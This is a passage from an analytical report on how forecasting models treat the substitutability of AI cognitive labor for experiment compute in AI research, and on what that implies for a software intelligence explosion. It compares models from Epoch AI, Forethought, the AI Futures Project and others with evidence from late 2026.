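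The next table shows how much throughput rises when coding labor grows and compute stays fixed. It is an original calculation, with γ = 0.5 and both inputs starting at one.

| Growth in coding labor | Defaults | σ = 0.71 | σ = 1 | No penalty for parallel coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| 10,000-fold | 6.7 | 3.9 | 10 | 22 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 13 | 4.9 | 32 | 43 |

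With γ = 0.5 and the default σ, the ceiling on throughput is about 87, but a millionfold increase in coding labor raises it only to 13. Removing the parallel penalty (changing the exponent on labor from 0.5 to 1) increases throughput more than raising σ to one does, at every size in the table. Over this range, returns to additional labor therefore matter at least as much as the elasticity. A low σ still has a large effect at the bottom of the table, where throughput with σ = 0.71 has almost reached its ceiling of 5.7.

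The elasticity between coding tasks matters most before coding is fully automated. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of coding tasks in unlimited quantities and people do the rest. With an elasticity of 0.33 between coding tasks, total coding labor can rise at most 32-fold. After the parallel penalty and the experiment bottleneck, throughput rises only 2.2-fold. If the elasticity were 0.61, the value GATE uses between labor tasks, throughput would rise only 3.7-fold.

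The AI Futures Project now forecasts full automation of coding about three to five years later than its *AI 2027* models did, and attributes much of the change to smaller speedups before that point. The calculation above shows why these speedups can be small even when AI does most of the coding.

The project assumes how AI companies divide their compute between experiments and other uses, rather than solving for the best division. This could make the bottleneck look somewhat tighter than it would be, because a laboratory with too many AI coders could switch some of the chips running them to experiments. But if experiments already used half of the chips, switching the other half to experiments would raise the ceiling by only 57 percent.

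### Research judgment

The third term in the AI Futures Model is research taste, T, meaning the ability to choose experiments that teach researchers the most. Research effort is the product of taste and throughput:

R = T·X

The project sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and assumes a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. Raising taste from the median to that level makes each experiment 3.7 times as useful without adding any chips.

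Taste multiplies the whole CES function, so it raises the ceiling as well as the current level of research effort. With the defaults above and the elasticity fixed at 0.87, a laboratory with 10,000 times its original coding labor has a throughput of 6.7. Raising taste from 1 to 3.7 brings research effort to about 25. To get the same result from coding labor alone, the laboratory would need almost 400 million times its original amount.

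If taste keeps improving as AI improves, the ceiling may stop being a limit at all. Let T grow as A^τ, so a one percent improvement in software raises taste by τ percent. With compute fixed and σ below one, throughput eventually levels off, and research effort grows only through taste. In the idea production function, with λ again the exponent on research effort, the condition for an explosion becomes

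φ + τλ > 1

If φ is below one, this condition is the same as τ > 1/r. It matches the earlier condition for software that reduces the compute each experiment needs, because getting twice as much information from each experiment has the same effect on research effort as running twice as many. At r = 3, taste would have to rise by more than a third of a percent for every one percent improvement in software.

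Taste is a kind of thinking, so σ = 0.87 in the AI Futures Model describes only how well coding can replace experiments. Thinking as a whole can replace them more easily than coding alone can. A model that puts all thinking into L would need a higher σ to give the same results, possibly above 1 if taste had no limit.

It probably does have a limit, though. Comparing human researchers gives no evidence about judgment far better than the best of them, and some experiments have results that no amount of judgment could predict. If AI systems learn taste mainly by seeing how experiments turn out, a shortage of experiments would also slow the growth of T.

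The table compares the simulators.

| Model | Inputs joined | Value of σ | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Tasks done by capital, labor and AI, in production and research | 0.5 to 0.67, according to Tadepalli | Median takeoff of about 3 years |
| GATE (2025) | Labor tasks | 0.61, adjustable from 0.17 to 0.83 | Growth 2 to 20 times its recent average during automation |
| | Labor and capital | 1, fixed | |
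| Eth and Davidson (2025) | None; research effort is one quantity | Absent | r of 1 to 4, mostly above the threshold for a software explosion |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | None; research effort is one quantity | Absent | r of about 1.2, with a range on both sides of the threshold |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Coding tasks | 0.33 by default | Full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than in the *AI 2027* models |
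| | Coding labor and experiment compute | 0.87, median estimate | |

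## How modelers justify the values they choose

Few people have tried to estimate σ for AI research directly, and Whitfill and Wu's attempt gave values both above and below one. Other modelers borrow a value from studies of factories, work backward from a guess about how fast research could possibly go, or set σ to one because that makes the equations easier. Cunningham and colleagues try to do without σ.

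### Borrowing from capital and labor

Epoch AI took its value of 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's study of manufacturing, without claiming that research works like manufacturing. It argued that complements are common in the rest of the economy, and that this is some evidence about AI research when nobody has a good estimate for it.

Estimates of substitution between capital and labor are a reasonable place to start, but they vary by study. Jones and Tonetti defend their σ of 0.3 between tasks by citing a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues, which argues for a mean of 0.3 between capital and labor. They also cite a newer paper by Oberfield and Raval and a 2025 paper by Young. The table shows the ceiling on research effort that each value would imply if it applied to thinking and experiments, with equal starting weights.

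| Source | σ between capital and labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues | 0.3 | 1.35 |
| Young | 0.4 to 0.5 | 1.6 to 2 |
| Oberfield and Raval | 0.5 to 0.7 | 2 to 5 |

With the mean from the meta-analysis, an unlimited supply of AI researchers could raise research effort by only 35 percent. Forethought had heard of a higher range, with ρ from −1.2 to −0.15 (σ from 0.45 to 0.87), which would let research effort rise to at most about 2 to 100 times its original level.

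Jones and Tonetti treat the capital-labor estimates as an upper bound on their own σ because those estimates also include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. Research laboratories can change their methods too, for instance by using a theoretical argument to avoid a long search through possible settings. A takeoff forecast needs the total response, including such changes, so the upper-bound argument doesn't justify choosing a lower σ for thinking and experiments than the capital-labor estimates.

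Jones and Tonetti also point to computers. Computing power has become vastly cheaper and more plentiful, yet computers' share of income in US private business fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. This fall is consistent with σ below one, in which case an input should earn a smaller share as it becomes more plentiful.

However, the share fell too little to fit σ = 0.3, unless something else was pushing it up. At σ = 0.3, a 17 percent rise in effective computing relative to other inputs would produce the whole decline, and a tenfold rise would have cut the share to about 0.02 percent. The observed decline implies σ = 0.86 if effective computing rose tenfold, and 0.95 if it rose a thousandfold. (These are original calculations.) In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines keep taking over new tasks, which raises their share and can explain the gap. But then the evidence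 supports a low σ only while the division of tasks stays the same. Once firms have reorganized around cheap computers, σ between computers and other inputs looks much closer to 1. The share also rose in the late 1990s, from 3.7 to 4.3 percent, while computers were getting cheaper.

Another problem is that factory studies measure the effect of adding workers, while AI could also make workers smarter and faster. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one, rather than its median one. The median guess was six times faster.

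If that is right, and better researchers count only as more thinking, σ must be above 0.72 with equal weights, or above 0.82 if compute has a weight of 0.67. A lower σ would put the ceiling below sixfold. But eight guesses are thin evidence, and the gain may come from choosing better experiments. In the AI Futures Model, that skill raises the ceiling, so a sixfold gain would be possible at any σ.

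### Working backward from a maximum speed

In a Forethought note, Tom Davidson, who also built the compute-centric model, rejects the factory estimates. One of his more important reasons is that the ceilings they imply seem too low. He considers how fast AI software could improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers started work today on today's chips. They could run experiments at a smaller scale, design them better, stop the unpromising ones early and optimize every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has much less to gain from such efforts and has no equivalent of the small-scale experiment.

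Forethought considers a maximum speed below 10 times today's implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. With equal weights and λ = 1, a maximum of 10 corresponds to σ = 0.77 and a maximum of 30 to σ = 0.83. Forethought uses these judgments to arrive at a most likely range for ρ of −0.2 to 0.

An advantage of this method is that a very rough guess about the maximum speed gives a fairly precise σ. Raising the guess from 10 to 1,000 moves σ only from 0.77 to 0.91. The other parameters don't change σ much either. With a maximum of 30, σ is 0.81 if compute has a weight of 0.45, 0.89 if the weight is 0.67, and 0.91 with equal weights and λ = 0.5.

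One problem with this method is that small differences in σ matter a lot when σ is near one. The method also cannot show that σ is one or more, because that would require believing that infinitely many researchers could make infinitely fast progress on a fixed set of chips. The guess about maximum speed is itself a guess about how well thinking can replace experiments. A maximum speed may be easier to think about than an elasticity, but nobody has observed anything like it.

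In the discussion under the note, a critic objected that the ceiling depends on an arbitrary starting point. The critic's example was a company with today's chips but only one researcher, Bob. There, ρ = −0.4 would imply that no number of superintelligent researchers could make progress more than about six times as fast as Bob does. That is absurd, since real laboratories already progress far more than six times as fast as Bob would. The critic made the same point in reverse about a company with today's staff and an abacus.

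The CES function can account for Bob's case. A ceiling of six assumes that compute accounts for half of research effort at the start. If that is true of today's laboratories and they have 1,000 researchers, compute would account for only 6 percent of research effort in Bob's company, and the ceiling there would be about 1,200 times his speed. The ceiling for today's laboratories therefore depends on whether compute does account for half of their research effort. The reply in the same discussion was that laboratories pay top researchers enormous salaries, while researchers still ask for more compute, so neither input can be close to worthless. This supports intermediate weights but provides little evidence about σ.

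Forethought tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion will happen despite compute bottlenecks. It defines an explosion here as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, with no additional hardware.

This is a very demanding definition. Suppose software efficiency initially triples every year, λ = 1, and laboratories get unlimited thinking on the first day. At σ = 0.83, the bottom of Forethought's range, a 100,000-fold improvement would still take 3.9 years if r = 3. For it to take only one year, σ would have to be at least 0.87 if r = 3, or 0.93 if r = 1.2. So the lower part of Forethought's preferred range rules out an explosion by this definition, unless better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. A probability below one half is consistent with this result, but doesn't mean that slower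 accelerations are equally unlikely.

### New methods in the long run

Forethought bases the upper end of its range on a different argument. Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, and the Cobb-Douglas function, with σ = 1, describes long-run economic growth well. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that σ is higher in the long run because people have time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. A sudden influx of workers, for example, is of little use at first because there isn't enough equipment for them.

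A small example shows how this can work. Suppose every research method needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, so for any single method σ is zero. A method produces a units of research effort from each unit of experiments and b units from each unit of thinking. Researchers can invent any method that satisfies

a^γ·b^(1−γ) = 1

so they can get more out of each experiment if they put in more thinking. A laboratory that chooses the best method for its inputs gets

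R = K^γ·L^(1−γ)

which is the Cobb-Douglas function. If γ = 0.5 and thinking becomes 10,000 times as plentiful, the laboratory switches to a method that gets 100 times as much from each experiment, and research effort rises 100-fold. With the old method it would not have risen at all.

But the long-run argument works only if methods can keep improving without limit. If no method can get more than 100 times as much from an experiment as today's methods do, research effort can't rise above 100 times its old level, however much thinking is available. For very large increases in thinking, the argument therefore depends on how much anyone could learn from a single experiment, which growth data for whole economies can't show.

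Jones's argument is consistent with the σ of 0.3 that he and Tonetti now use, because that value describes substitution between tasks, not between capital and labor. The figures for computers also fit his argument.

In an economy, the adjustment can take decades. Forethought thinks that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize their research in days or weeks, in which case we might only ever see a σ close to one. That may be true of changes that need only thought, but other new methods need experiments of their own. For example, researchers can't trust a new way of predicting the results of large training runs from small ones until they have compared its predictions with some large runs.

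Forethought illustrates how thinking could in principle replace compute completely with an example it tentatively credits to Ryan Greenblatt. Infinitely many AI systems could simulate any experiment by reasoning through the arithmetic of a neural network. Forethought says this would not be feasible in practice. On a fixed stock of chips, it would take far more compute than running the experiment, because an AI system that multiplies two numbers by reasoning uses billions of times as many chip operations as the multiplication itself. The example would make more sense in biology, where AI systems could replace some laboratory work with simulations.

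Forethought roughly ranks its reasons, and the top one is that AI progress has several possible sources, including small experiments, better scaffolding and better training data, and laboratories will use whichever depends least on compute. This assumes that one source can replace the others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where it can't, in which a system needs two processes that use equal amounts of compute, so eliminating the compute used by one only doubles overall efficiency. Some sources also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

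### Setting σ to one

Many models use σ = 1 without much argument. This value allows for some bottleneck, since extra thinking brings diminishing gains, and it needs only one additional number. Forethought says that its earlier report on the software intelligence explosion assumed σ = 1, and that this was probably a bit too high.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses the same assumption for research in general. It argues that AI would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Its basic model counts only cognitive research effort, which would have to grow about 600-fold over those ten years. A footnote then adds physical labor and equipment:

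R = L^0.7·K^0.3

The exponent of 0.7 comes from US National Science Foundation data, in which labor makes up about 70 percent of research and development spending. With this formula and constant physical inputs, the thinking needed to make progress ten times as fast at the outset rises from about 21 times today's level to 80 times. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for more, adding a further factor of ten for a total of 10,000. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort, so they conclude that physical bottlenecks would not prevent the acceleration.

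The spending data do not support σ = 1, though. A laboratory that minimizes its costs could spend 70 percent of its budget on labor today at any σ. The share would stay at 70 percent as thinking became cheaper only if σ = 1, and a figure for a single period can't show whether it would. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that human labor is not the same as cognitive labor, since some research staff do physical work.

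The table, calculated for this report, uses their other parameters (λ = 0.75 and φ = −1.4) and holds physical inputs constant. It shows the most years' worth of progress, at the usual rate, that could occur in a decade if unlimited thinking were available from the first day.

| σ | Most progress possible in ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 years |
| 0.7 | 41 years |
| 0.83 | 112 years |
| 0.9 | 231 years |
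| 1 | no limit |

A century of progress in a decade requires σ of at least 0.82. At σ = 1, the ten-million-fold increase in the conservative scenario would yield about 170 years of progress. If σ is 0.7, no amount of thinking can make up for the missing physical inputs. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed value of σ, even though the assumption looks like a technical convenience.

Physical inputs might not stay constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to move into running experiments under the direction of AI, and robots to take over later. If physical inputs grew by 20 percent a year, the figure for σ = 0.7 would rise from 41 years to 61. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that the average rate of progress doesn't depend on the slowest fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance by a century while drug development lagged behind. This is true if "a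 century of progress" means an average over fields. For a century of progress in medicine, the upper rows of the table are more relevant, because they cover cases where thinking is a poor substitute for physical experiments.

MacAskill and Moorhouse test one harsher assumption in a footnote, based on a suggestion by Trammell. If research eventually consists of waiting for experiments that have to run one after another, progress might rise only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then make progress about 13 times as fast, if ideas did not also get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the case is no longer clear once ideas do get harder to find.

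### Measuring the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues think it is not obvious what function combines human researchers, AI and experimental compute, because nobody understands the returns to intelligence well enough. They therefore try to measure the feedback loop's current strength. The test from the section on software-only explosions multiplies the return to research by two elasticities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above one.

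The modelers set the return to research at about one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. To link algorithms to capabilities, they use a slope of 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, and assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The remaining elasticity has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which gives their threshold of 15 percent per index point.

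To compare this with what has happened, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero, so the gain works out to 9 percent per point.

This calculation doesn't require a value for σ, a weight on compute or a definition of an experiment. If a shortage of compute is already holding researchers back, a more capable model will raise research effort by less, and the measurement will reflect that smaller increase. In principle, this makes it the best of the approaches for judging whether acceleration is self-sustaining today.

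The result is sensitive to the other inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency for the entire training process improves tenfold a year. With that figure, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent they observed.

The 9 percent could also be too high. It measures a gain in people's productivity, and people are only one input to research. If labor has a weight of 0.55, a fourfold gain in labor productivity raises research effort only 2.1-fold at σ = 1, or 5 percent per point. At σ = 0.7 the figure is 4 percent, so σ still matters very little at this scale. The engineers may also have overestimated the gain. In METR's *Notes*, Kwa uses the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge to argue that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. An exact doubling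 over the same 16 points would be 4 percent per point, before adjusting for labor's weight.

The gain per point may also have risen over time, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the first eight points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the next eight brought the total to four times, the gain over the last eight would be about 13 percent per point.

Even a perfect measurement would describe only the present. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, substitutability controls how quickly research effort becomes less responsive to capabilities once experimental compute is scarce. Suppose a laboratory finds that the product of the three terms is 1.3, and thinking accounts for 55 percent of its research effort. If nothing else changes, acceleration will end when that share falls to 42 percent. With research compute constant, this happens after thinking has grown about threefold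 at σ = 0.7, 13-fold at σ = 0.83 and 165-fold at σ = 0.91, and it never happens at σ = 1. The laboratory would get the same measurement today in all four cases, so it would have to repeat the measurement as AI labor grows to find out which case it is in.

### Evidence from late 2026

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided the first detailed outside look at acceleration in a leading laboratory. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), on well-defined tasks, Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other laboratories are included.

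METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that fully recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. METR's finding is good evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, but it doesn't necessarily show that σ is fairly high, even though a low σ implies a low ceiling.

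That conclusion would follow only if research compute had been constant, because the ceiling rises in proportion to it. The table, another original calculation, shows how much cognitive labor must have grown for a laboratory's research effort to rise fourfold in a year, if compute had a weight of 0.45 at the start.

| σ | Research compute constant | Research compute up 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | impossible | 5.2-fold |
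| 0.5 | impossible | 4.8-fold |
| 0.7 | 51-fold | 4.7-fold |
| 1 | 12-fold | 4.7-fold |
| 2 | 8-fold | 4.6-fold |

With constant compute, the fourfold increase would rule out the two lowest values of σ, and even a crude measure of cognitive labor could separate the rest. If compute grows 3.3-fold, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for all AI chips, every value fits almost equally well, because when thinking and experiments grow by similar proportions, research effort grows by about the same proportion however easily one can replace the other. Nobody can measure effective cognitive labor well enough to tell a 4.6-fold increase from a 4.8-fold one.

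According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But the experimental input is the compute researchers use to test ideas, which is separate from the compute used to train the models themselves. Tadepalli argues that research and development compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. Outsiders will find this hard to check, because METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative.

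OpenAI's data raise a similar difficulty. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the figures, which cover 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, including an internal one. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

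The sudden improvement could have come from AI's contributions to research, but it could also have come from compute. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using compute it had not previously been able to exploit. If so, the improvement is very weak evidence about AI's contribution to research, let alone about σ. The commenter does not claim to know that this explanation is correct, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

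An earlier acceleration was just as hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that capabilities began to improve faster around the time laboratories scaled up inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and trained models to reason step by step. One of the report's four measures showed no acceleration.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), adds the company's own loss curve and points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated.

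If training runs were smaller than people thought, algorithms must have improved more than they thought, which suggests a higher return to research and a lower threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' test. This does not show that thinking has replaced compute, because researchers may have needed a great many experiments to find those algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

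Learning about σ from the pace of progress would require data from a lab whose cognitive labor grew much faster than its research compute. OpenAI may already be such a lab, given how fast its internal use of AI for coding has grown, but it would have to publish how much experimental compute its researchers had over the same period and how much faster they improved its algorithms.
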